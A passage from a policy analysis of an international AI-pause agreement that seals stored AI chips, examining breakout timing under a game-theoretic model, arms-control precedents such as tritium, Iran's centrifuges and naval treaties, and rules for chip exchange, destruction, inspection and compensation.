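A country gets 1.0 from a race, so neither country would still choose the agreement in month 24, but the pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years.

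The exact month means very little. Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last through month 31.8, but at twice the cost it could not begin. The limit would fall to month 10.9 either if the leader needed two months to restart after a discovery or if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six.

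The result also changes if the countries are more evenly matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would fail from the start at the original monitoring cost. This is awkward for Plan A, because the AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier.

The biggest assumption in Gan's model may be that passing the leader's paused AI is decisive. In Gan's calculations, a follower that cheated on the first day of a three-year pause could overtake that AI without any response. But once the leader restarted on schedule, it would still be first to build an AI that surpassed human scientists in every field. Gan's model therefore applies when a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the country holding it could use it to attack. If only the country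 that finished the race first gained anything, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

The time needed to overtake one of two countries can fall even if neither country's capabilities change, though this general point is easier to accept than the dates. Whether the same would happen with sealed chips depends mainly on whether the cause of that fall would still be present.

### What happens to the clock if computing power stops growing?

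Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year whatever the two countries do. An agreement that stopped chip production would remove that growth. Halving the growth in the follower's research capacity increases its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Setting that growth to zero in the same equation, with the other numbers unchanged, gives about 15 months. The follower would then need 15 months whether it cheated on the first day of the agreement or ten years later.

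The window would therefore stop shrinking. Gan's proof that it eventually becomes too short depends on the follower's research capacity continuing to grow. Without that growth, monitoring that deters cheating at the start also deters it later, provided the cost of monitoring and the countries' payoffs stay the same. The window would keep shrinking if existing chips were sealed but factories kept producing new ones and putting them in storage that the follower could reopen, because the follower's research capacity after a breakout would grow with the stock.

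If algorithms keep improving during a pause, the agreement could still reach its limit. Gan's pause stops research on both sides, but a real agreement might permit some research or fail to detect it. Suppose the follower's algorithms improve threefold a year, and that this helps its research as much as three times as many chips would. Its research would then speed up by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, a year, compared with 2 in Gan's example, and the agreement would reach its limit around month 25 instead of month 18.9. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, the limit would come after a little over six years, provided the pause lasted that long.

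These figures extend the model beyond what Gan tested, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that stopping hardware growth would gain little time if algorithms kept improving at near their recent pace. Restricting both hardware growth and algorithmic progress could make a five-year pause feasible under assumptions that otherwise allow only a year and a half.

Reassembly changes the response window as well. If the follower needs four months to put its chips back together, the leader has four more months to discover the breakout. But the leader's chips may also be in storage:

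response window = follower's reassembly time + follower's catch-up time − leader's restart time

If both countries need four months, separation gives the leader no extra time to restart. The leader gains the full four months only if it can respond without its own sealed chips, for example with sanctions, sabotage or a military strike on the cluster. A smaller country that cannot do these things might therefore insist on keeping some of its chips ready for use, which would reduce the other side's warning time.

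## How have other agreements dealt with stored equipment that ages?

Governments have often had to decide what to do with unused weapons and machines that might be used again. Tritium, centrifuges, battleships and tanks age differently from accelerators, but their history suggests which rules for ageing stock might work.

### Tritium, which decays by itself

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion of a nuclear warhead. Half of it decays every 12.3 years, or about 5.5% a year, so technicians have to keep replacing it. Britain's Trident warhead yields about 100 kilotons as designed but only 0.3 kilotons without the tritium, according to Robert Kelley, writing in 2020 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

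In September 1988 J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and three co-authors proposed in *Science* that this decay should drive arms reductions. The United States and the Soviet Union would both stop making tritium and shrink their arsenals as the existing supply disappeared:

warheads supplied after t years = starting number × 0.5^(t ÷ 12.3)

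The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Tritium Factor* describes a workshop on whether the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to stop producing tritium, a warhead ingredient that decays by half every 12.3 years. Without new tritium, an arsenal of 10,000 warheads would fall to 5,000 after 12.3 years and 2,500 after 24.6. Both sides would lose the same share at the same time. The moment seemed right for such a halt because the United States had just closed its tritium reactors over safety and contamination. An Energy Department memo from June 1988 had already called the idea "dangerously simplistic".

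The two governments never agreed to it. The United States made no tritium for weapons for years after 1988. It maintained its warheads with gas from dismantled ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Energy's Tritium Production Program*. This worked because the arsenal was shrinking for other reasons. The US stockpile fell from about 23,000 warheads in 1988 to about 10,000 in 2003, a drop of 57%, and the same share of tritium decays in 15 years.

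Each cut to the arsenal postponed the date when the United States would need more tritium. *Nuclear Materials*, a 1993 report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, estimated that the reserve and the recycled gas would last until 2012. The Congressional Research Service later put the date at 2005 for the arsenal allowed by the START I treaty and 2011 for the smaller one planned under START II. In 2003 the government began using commercial power reactors to make tritium, according to Lyncean Group's *US tritium production for the nuclear weapons stockpile* (2020). Tritium's decay had forced the government to find a new supply, but it kept its arsenal.

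The proposal therefore depends completely on stopping production. Kelley revived it as a tritium cut-off treaty, under which 75% of the weapons that use tritium might be gone after 25 years. Owners would first refresh their warheads from reserves, then move their dwindling tritium to the weapons they valued most. In *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, Kalinowski and Colschen (1995) proposed putting all civilian facilities that make or handle tritium under international control. Arifur Rahman (2026) argues in *Tritium's Challenge to Disarmament Irreversibility* that the main weakness is secret production in research reactors or accelerators. But a secret stockpile is of little use because tritium keeps decaying.

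A secret stockpile of AI chips has no such drawback. If sealed chips failed at the same rate as Delta's H100s, 0.82% a year, half would still work after 84 years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the stock's effective compute would double about every eight months.

The closest equivalent to tritium would be something a chip needs that runs out. Finke mentions proposals in which the parties collectively hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. If chips stopped working unless all the parties renewed a key every few months, they would become unusable much faster than a warhead does. But current chips are not secure enough for this, and a state with years to work on sealed chips might find a way around the lock.

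### Centrifuges kept as spares

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the closest precedent for storing chips. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it, and a country with enough of them can make material for a bomb. SIPRI reports that Iran agreed to cut its basic model, the IR-1, from nearly 20,000 machines to about 6,100, and was allowed to enrich uranium with 5,060 of those. Iran stored the surplus at Natanz, including about 2,000 machines from its underground plant at Fordow, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the stored machines continuously.

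Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could take centrifuges out of storage only to replace others, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, which left it with over two spares for every machine it could run. JINSA, a US think tank critical of the deal, objected that stored machines would make it easier for Iran to rebuild its capacity, and wanted Iran to destroy them.

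The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran began breaking the deal's limits in July 2019. That autumn it started installing newer centrifuges and resumed enrichment at Fordow with IR-1s that had stayed there. By the middle of 2021 it had installed about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges in the main hall at Natanz. It had stored about that many under the deal, so most were probably the same machines. An IR-2m does roughly four or five times as much work as an IR-1, so 1,000 of them could do nearly as much as the 5,060 IR-1s the deal had allowed Iran to run.

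Iran appears to have had much less use for the old IR-1s. It added about 1,000 to its production lines at Natanz and left most of the rest idle because it was also building newer models. This is consistent with the obsolescence argument, but the IR-1s had become obsolete only because production had restarted.

Iran's breakout time is the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. US officials estimated this at about a year while Iran kept to the deal, three or four months in early 2021, and about 12 days in February 2023. In July 2024 the US secretary of state put it at one or two weeks. These estimates stopped being useful in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment sites.

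The centrifuges explain only part of the fall. Iran had also accumulated uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little more enrichment work to reach weapons grade. Similarly, a state with a capable old AI model may need only a little more training to get a dangerous one. Inspectors of a sealed chip stock would therefore also have to know which models its owner has.

### Battleships with a replacement age

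The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of five powers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. As Scher and colleagues note, the treaty required the powers to scrap dozens of ships, exchange inventories and notify each other when they replaced a ship.

A country could replace a ship 20 years after its completion and start building the replacement after 17. It had to disable the old ship within six months of the new one's completion and scrap it within 18 months. It could immediately replace a ship lost by accident. With a few exceptions, no country could start a new capital ship until November 1931, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended this ban to the end of 1936. The London treaty also set shorter replacement ages for smaller vessels, such as 13 years for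 submarines.

These rules prevented two kinds of cheating that would also tempt the owner of stored chips. A country could not keep an old ship in reserve after its replacement arrived, and it could not claim that a fairly new ship was worn out. The limit also applied to total tonnage, so a country could not get around it by replacing several small ships with the same number of large ones.

Tonnage was still an imperfect measure of strength. The US battleship *West Virginia*, completed in 1923, displaced about 33,000 tons and could make 21 knots. The *North Carolina*, completed in 1941, nominally displaced 35,000 tons, carried one more gun of the same calibre and was about six knots faster. Existing ships could also improve. The treaty restricted changes to their guns and side armour, but Japan gave its old *Kongō*-class ships new engines in the 1930s that raised their speed to about 30 knots.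 Better algorithms could similarly improve the performance of old chips without anyone breaking the seals on them.

The treaty did not last as long as its 20-year replacement age. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, which expired two years later. The *West Virginia* was not due for replacement until 1943.

### Tanks from Soviet storage yards

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with thousands of old tanks in reserve, many of which had been stored outdoors for decades. Nobody outside Russia knew how many would work. The International Institute for Strategic Studies listed about 10,200 stored tanks before the invasion and lowered its figure to about 5,000 a year later. Volunteers who study satellite photographs counted about 7,300 in open yards before the war.

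In March 2022 Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that nine out of ten stored tanks meant for one Russian regiment were unusable, partly because thieves had taken their optics and electronics. Russia's stored tanks as a whole were in much better condition. The IISS estimated that Russia returned between 1,180 and 1,280 of them to service in 2023. The Royal United Services Institute reported in early 2024 that Russian industry was delivering about 1,500 tanks a year, around 80% of them refurbished.

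By mid-2025 the volunteers could find only about 3,000 tanks in the yards, most of them visibly decayed or stripped. Roughly 4,300, or nearly 60%, had left the yards in just over three years. Fewer must have reached the front, since repair plants used some for parts. Russia took the better tanks first, then brought out T-62s, designed around 1960, in 2022 and even older T-54s and T-55s in 2023. Many needed new engines, sights or armour. The oldest tanks were so vulnerable to modern weapons that crews sometimes used them as artillery, firing from a distance.

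Chips in a dry, guarded warehouse should survive better than tanks in a Siberian field, so the tanks are more useful as evidence of how an owner behaves than of how chips will age. Russia did not need every stored tank to work, and it accepted models that no army would have bought. How quickly tanks returned to service depended on how fast repair plants could work, just as the speed of reassembling a large chip stock may depend on how many technicians and switches the owner has. Outsiders could learn little from a list of 10,200 tanks about how many could fight, so a chip register needs to record condition as well as numbers.

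### Should owners be allowed to swap old chips for new ones?

Scher and colleagues would let factories replace ageing chips, but they do not say whether the owner of powered-off chips could exchange them for a newer model, or at what rate.

The simplest rule would forbid any exchange and let the stock shrink as chips failed. This follows the logic of the tritium proposal, but sealed chips probably fail so rarely that the rule would have little effect for decades. A like-for-like rule, as in the Iran deal, would let owners replace a failed H100 only with another H100. That would prevent modernisation, but failures would no longer reduce the stock, even slightly.

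Under the Iran nuclear deal, the sealed stock of centrifuges supplied spares for those in permitted use. No published draft agreement on AI chips seems to propose the same arrangement. Suppose a party runs a million H100s under supervision and has another 100,000 under seal. If between 0.82% and 9% of the running chips fail each year, it needs 8,200 to 90,000 replacements annually. The sealed stock would run out in about one to 12 years, and its owner would get some value from every chip. Inspectors would have to collect each dead chip before releasing a replacement. They would also have to stop factories from supplying replacements, or the sealed stock would never shrink.

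### Counting chips or computing power

If an owner could exchange old chips for new ones one for one, 100,000 H100s could become 100,000 Rubins, and the stock's speed in 16-bit arithmetic would quadruple. If the rule instead capped the stock's total computing power, the owner could have only about 24,700 Rubins. Even this exchange would make a breakout easier, because the Rubins would draw about 62 megawatts instead of 128, take up less space and come with new warranties and current software.

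Scher and colleagues count computing power, but they define their unit, the H100-equivalent, in two ways that agree only for some chips. The first is the H100's 16-bit speed, and the second is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 15,824. To get the TPP, an inspector multiplies the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. US export rules use the highest result among the formats the chip supports:

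H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Rubin: 4,000 × 16 = 64,000, but 17,500 × 8 = 140,000

A Rubin is therefore worth 4 H100s by the first definition and 8.8 by the second, TPP. Under TPP, an owner could exchange 100,000 H100s for only about 11,300 Rubins. Two Rubins would exceed the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents for a monitored cluster under TPP, whereas the first definition would allow three. TPP is safer for exchanges because a state planning a breakout would use whichever number format worked best.

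The United States has already tried to cap computing power by country. The AI Diffusion Framework, a rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have limited most countries to imports with a total TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, between 2025 and 2027 (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule before the caps could have much effect (Steptoe, *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*).

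Chips below a certain performance, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count against the cap. Exempting stored hardware this way would be a mistake. A V100 has a TPP of only about 2,000 and would also have been exempt, yet 100,000 V100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight months. An agreement that lasts for decades should count every chip toward the total, however weak, or old stock will no longer be covered while it is still dangerous.

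### Lowering the limits as algorithms improve

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling threefold a year. They point out that the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. This is one of their main reasons for restricting research.

A limit of 16 H100s that fell threefold each year would reach about five chips after one year and less than one after three. If research restrictions meant the limit had to fall only 1.5-fold a year, it would still be about two chips after five years. Lowering the limit can therefore make up for slow progress that continues despite a research ban, but it cannot replace the ban, because without one inspectors would soon have to search homes and small offices. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight H100s,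 and they already expect a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce.

The draft agreement has no schedule for changing its limits. The director-general of its technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change. A country that owned a lot of old hardware would have an obvious reason to veto a lower limit.

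The parties could avoid this by reversing the default. They could agree at the start that all limits fall by a third each year unless the council votes to stop the reduction, so a veto would keep the limits falling. A one-third reduction matches a 1.5-fold gain. No source proposes this rule, and it could still be too slow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. The director-general's emergency power would therefore still be necessary.

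Finke considers the opposite change, in which the parties raise the limit as AI becomes safer. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. He also warns that developers who are confident an agreement will lapse on a known date may use the time before it to prepare. With sealed chips, they could train technicians, update software and buy switches, which would also shorten an illegal breakout. The parties could lower the limits as algorithms improve and decide separately whether AI had become safe enough to raise them. If they combined the two decisions, a government might demand a higher limit because safety had improved, even though better algorithms had already made the old limit looser in practice.

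Falling limits matter for the sealed stock mainly if the agreement caps how much hardware a party may store. A party allowed 100,000 H100-equivalents at the start would have to give up a third of its remaining stock each year. It could move those chips to supervised work if inspectors could reliably monitor them, and would otherwise have to destroy them.

### How fast would owners have to destroy their chips?

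No published draft includes an annual schedule for destroying stored chips. The following figures are an extrapolation from the tritium idea. They start with 100,000 sealed H100s and ignore failures:

| Share destroyed each year | Chips left after 5 years | Effective H100s if algorithms improve 1.5 times a year | Effective H100s if they improve 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 759,000 | 24 million |
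| 5.5% (the rate of tritium decay) | 75,400 | 572,000 | 18 million |
| 20% | 32,800 | 249,000 | 8 million |
| 33% | 13,200 | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| 67% | 410 | 3,100 | 100,000 |

Destroying stored chips at the rate tritium decays would achieve very little. To keep a stock from becoming more capable against a fixed target, its owner would have to destroy a third of it each year under an effective research ban, or two-thirds each year if companies kept publishing their research. At two-thirds a year, the parties might as well destroy everything at the start. Destroying a third each year looks feasible, especially if nobody is certain at the start that the agreement will last.

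Owners would have a commercial reason to offer their oldest chips first, and 10,000 A100s have only as much computing power as about 3,200 H100s. If the schedule counted chips, a party could meet its quota for years with hardware it hardly valued, much as nuclear powers under a cut-off would save their tritium for their best warheads. The schedule should therefore require a share of total computing power and let each owner choose which chips to destroy. The Washington treaty's deadlines are a useful model. An owner might have to make each year's chips inoperable within a month and shred them within six, with inspectors present at both stages.

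A real objection to destroying the hardware is that destruction is permanent. If AI turned out to be safe after five years, the parties would have wasted hardware that people could have used for medicine or science. The loss would be smaller than it sounds if factories had kept producing chips, because newer ones could do the same work for much less money, but it would be larger if the parties had also closed the factories.

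### How often should inspectors test the stock?

Inspectors have to check both that the chips are still there and how many of them work. They could check that the stock is complete every 90 days, to match the draft's register updates. Tests of whether the chips work can be less frequent, and once a year seems reasonable. Titan's cards ran well for more than two years before thousands failed, so inspectors who tested only every three years could miss most of a similar decline.

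A sample large enough to measure failures is far too small to reliably detect small thefts. If inspectors check 300 chips a year, as suggested earlier, they have a 95% chance of discovering that 1,000 out of 100,000 are missing. To have the same chance of detecting the loss of 100 chips, they would need to check about 2,950. Just 17 stolen chips would exceed the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster, and inspectors would need to check about 16,000 to detect that loss. They would do better to seal whole racks or containers, watch them with cameras and count every seal.

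The response deadlines would also need regular review if the research or production that Scher and colleagues would permit shortened a rival's catch-up time, as in Gan's model. Checking the cameras and seals once a year might be acceptable when a breakout takes 409 days, but would be too infrequent when it takes 131.

### The price of leaving scarce chips idle

At October 2026 rents of about $24,000 a year for each H100, sealing 100,000 of them would cost their owners about $2.4 billion a year in lost revenue, and sealing a million would cost $24 billion. Buying 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, an amount the owners would lose in rent in about 16 months. These figures assume that rents stay the same, which is unlikely under an agreement.

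A chip that is one generation old can still be in heavy demand. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, while Nvidia was said to have about 700,000 in stock. US rules issued that month replaced a presumption of refusal for H200 sales to China with case-by-case decisions. Applicants had to certify, among other things, that their sales would not significantly delay American orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) interprets the change as a sign of a broader willingness to accept managed access in place of strict exclusion.

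Parties to a storage agreement would face similar pressure. Cloud companies and their customers would argue that the sealed chips were old, that hospitals and laboratories needed them, and that inspectors could supervise a few thousand more. The argument would be strongest in the first years, when the chips could earn the most and monitoring would be least reliable. Later, the owners would lose less by leaving the chips sealed, but governments might also see less reason to pay for guards, even though better algorithms would have made each chip more dangerous.

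Compensation would remove some of the pressure to release sealed chips, because companies would no longer lobby for the return of chips the government had bought. Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays for it, and they suggest this as a legal route to consolidating chips. The government would then own hardware it had promised not to use, but it could avoid this problem by paying to have the chips destroyed or by giving another party joint control of the store.

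A credible release date would also help. Scher and colleagues expect that engineers could fit existing chips with secure monitoring within one to two years of the technology being ready, provided inspectors were already tracking the chips. Owners might accept a few years of lost rent if they expected to be allowed supervised use afterwards. The parties could release the chips in small groups, with slow connections between them, and stop if inspectors found any sign of forbidden training. If the monitoring technology was not ready, the parties would have to either pay the owners for longer or start destroying the chips.
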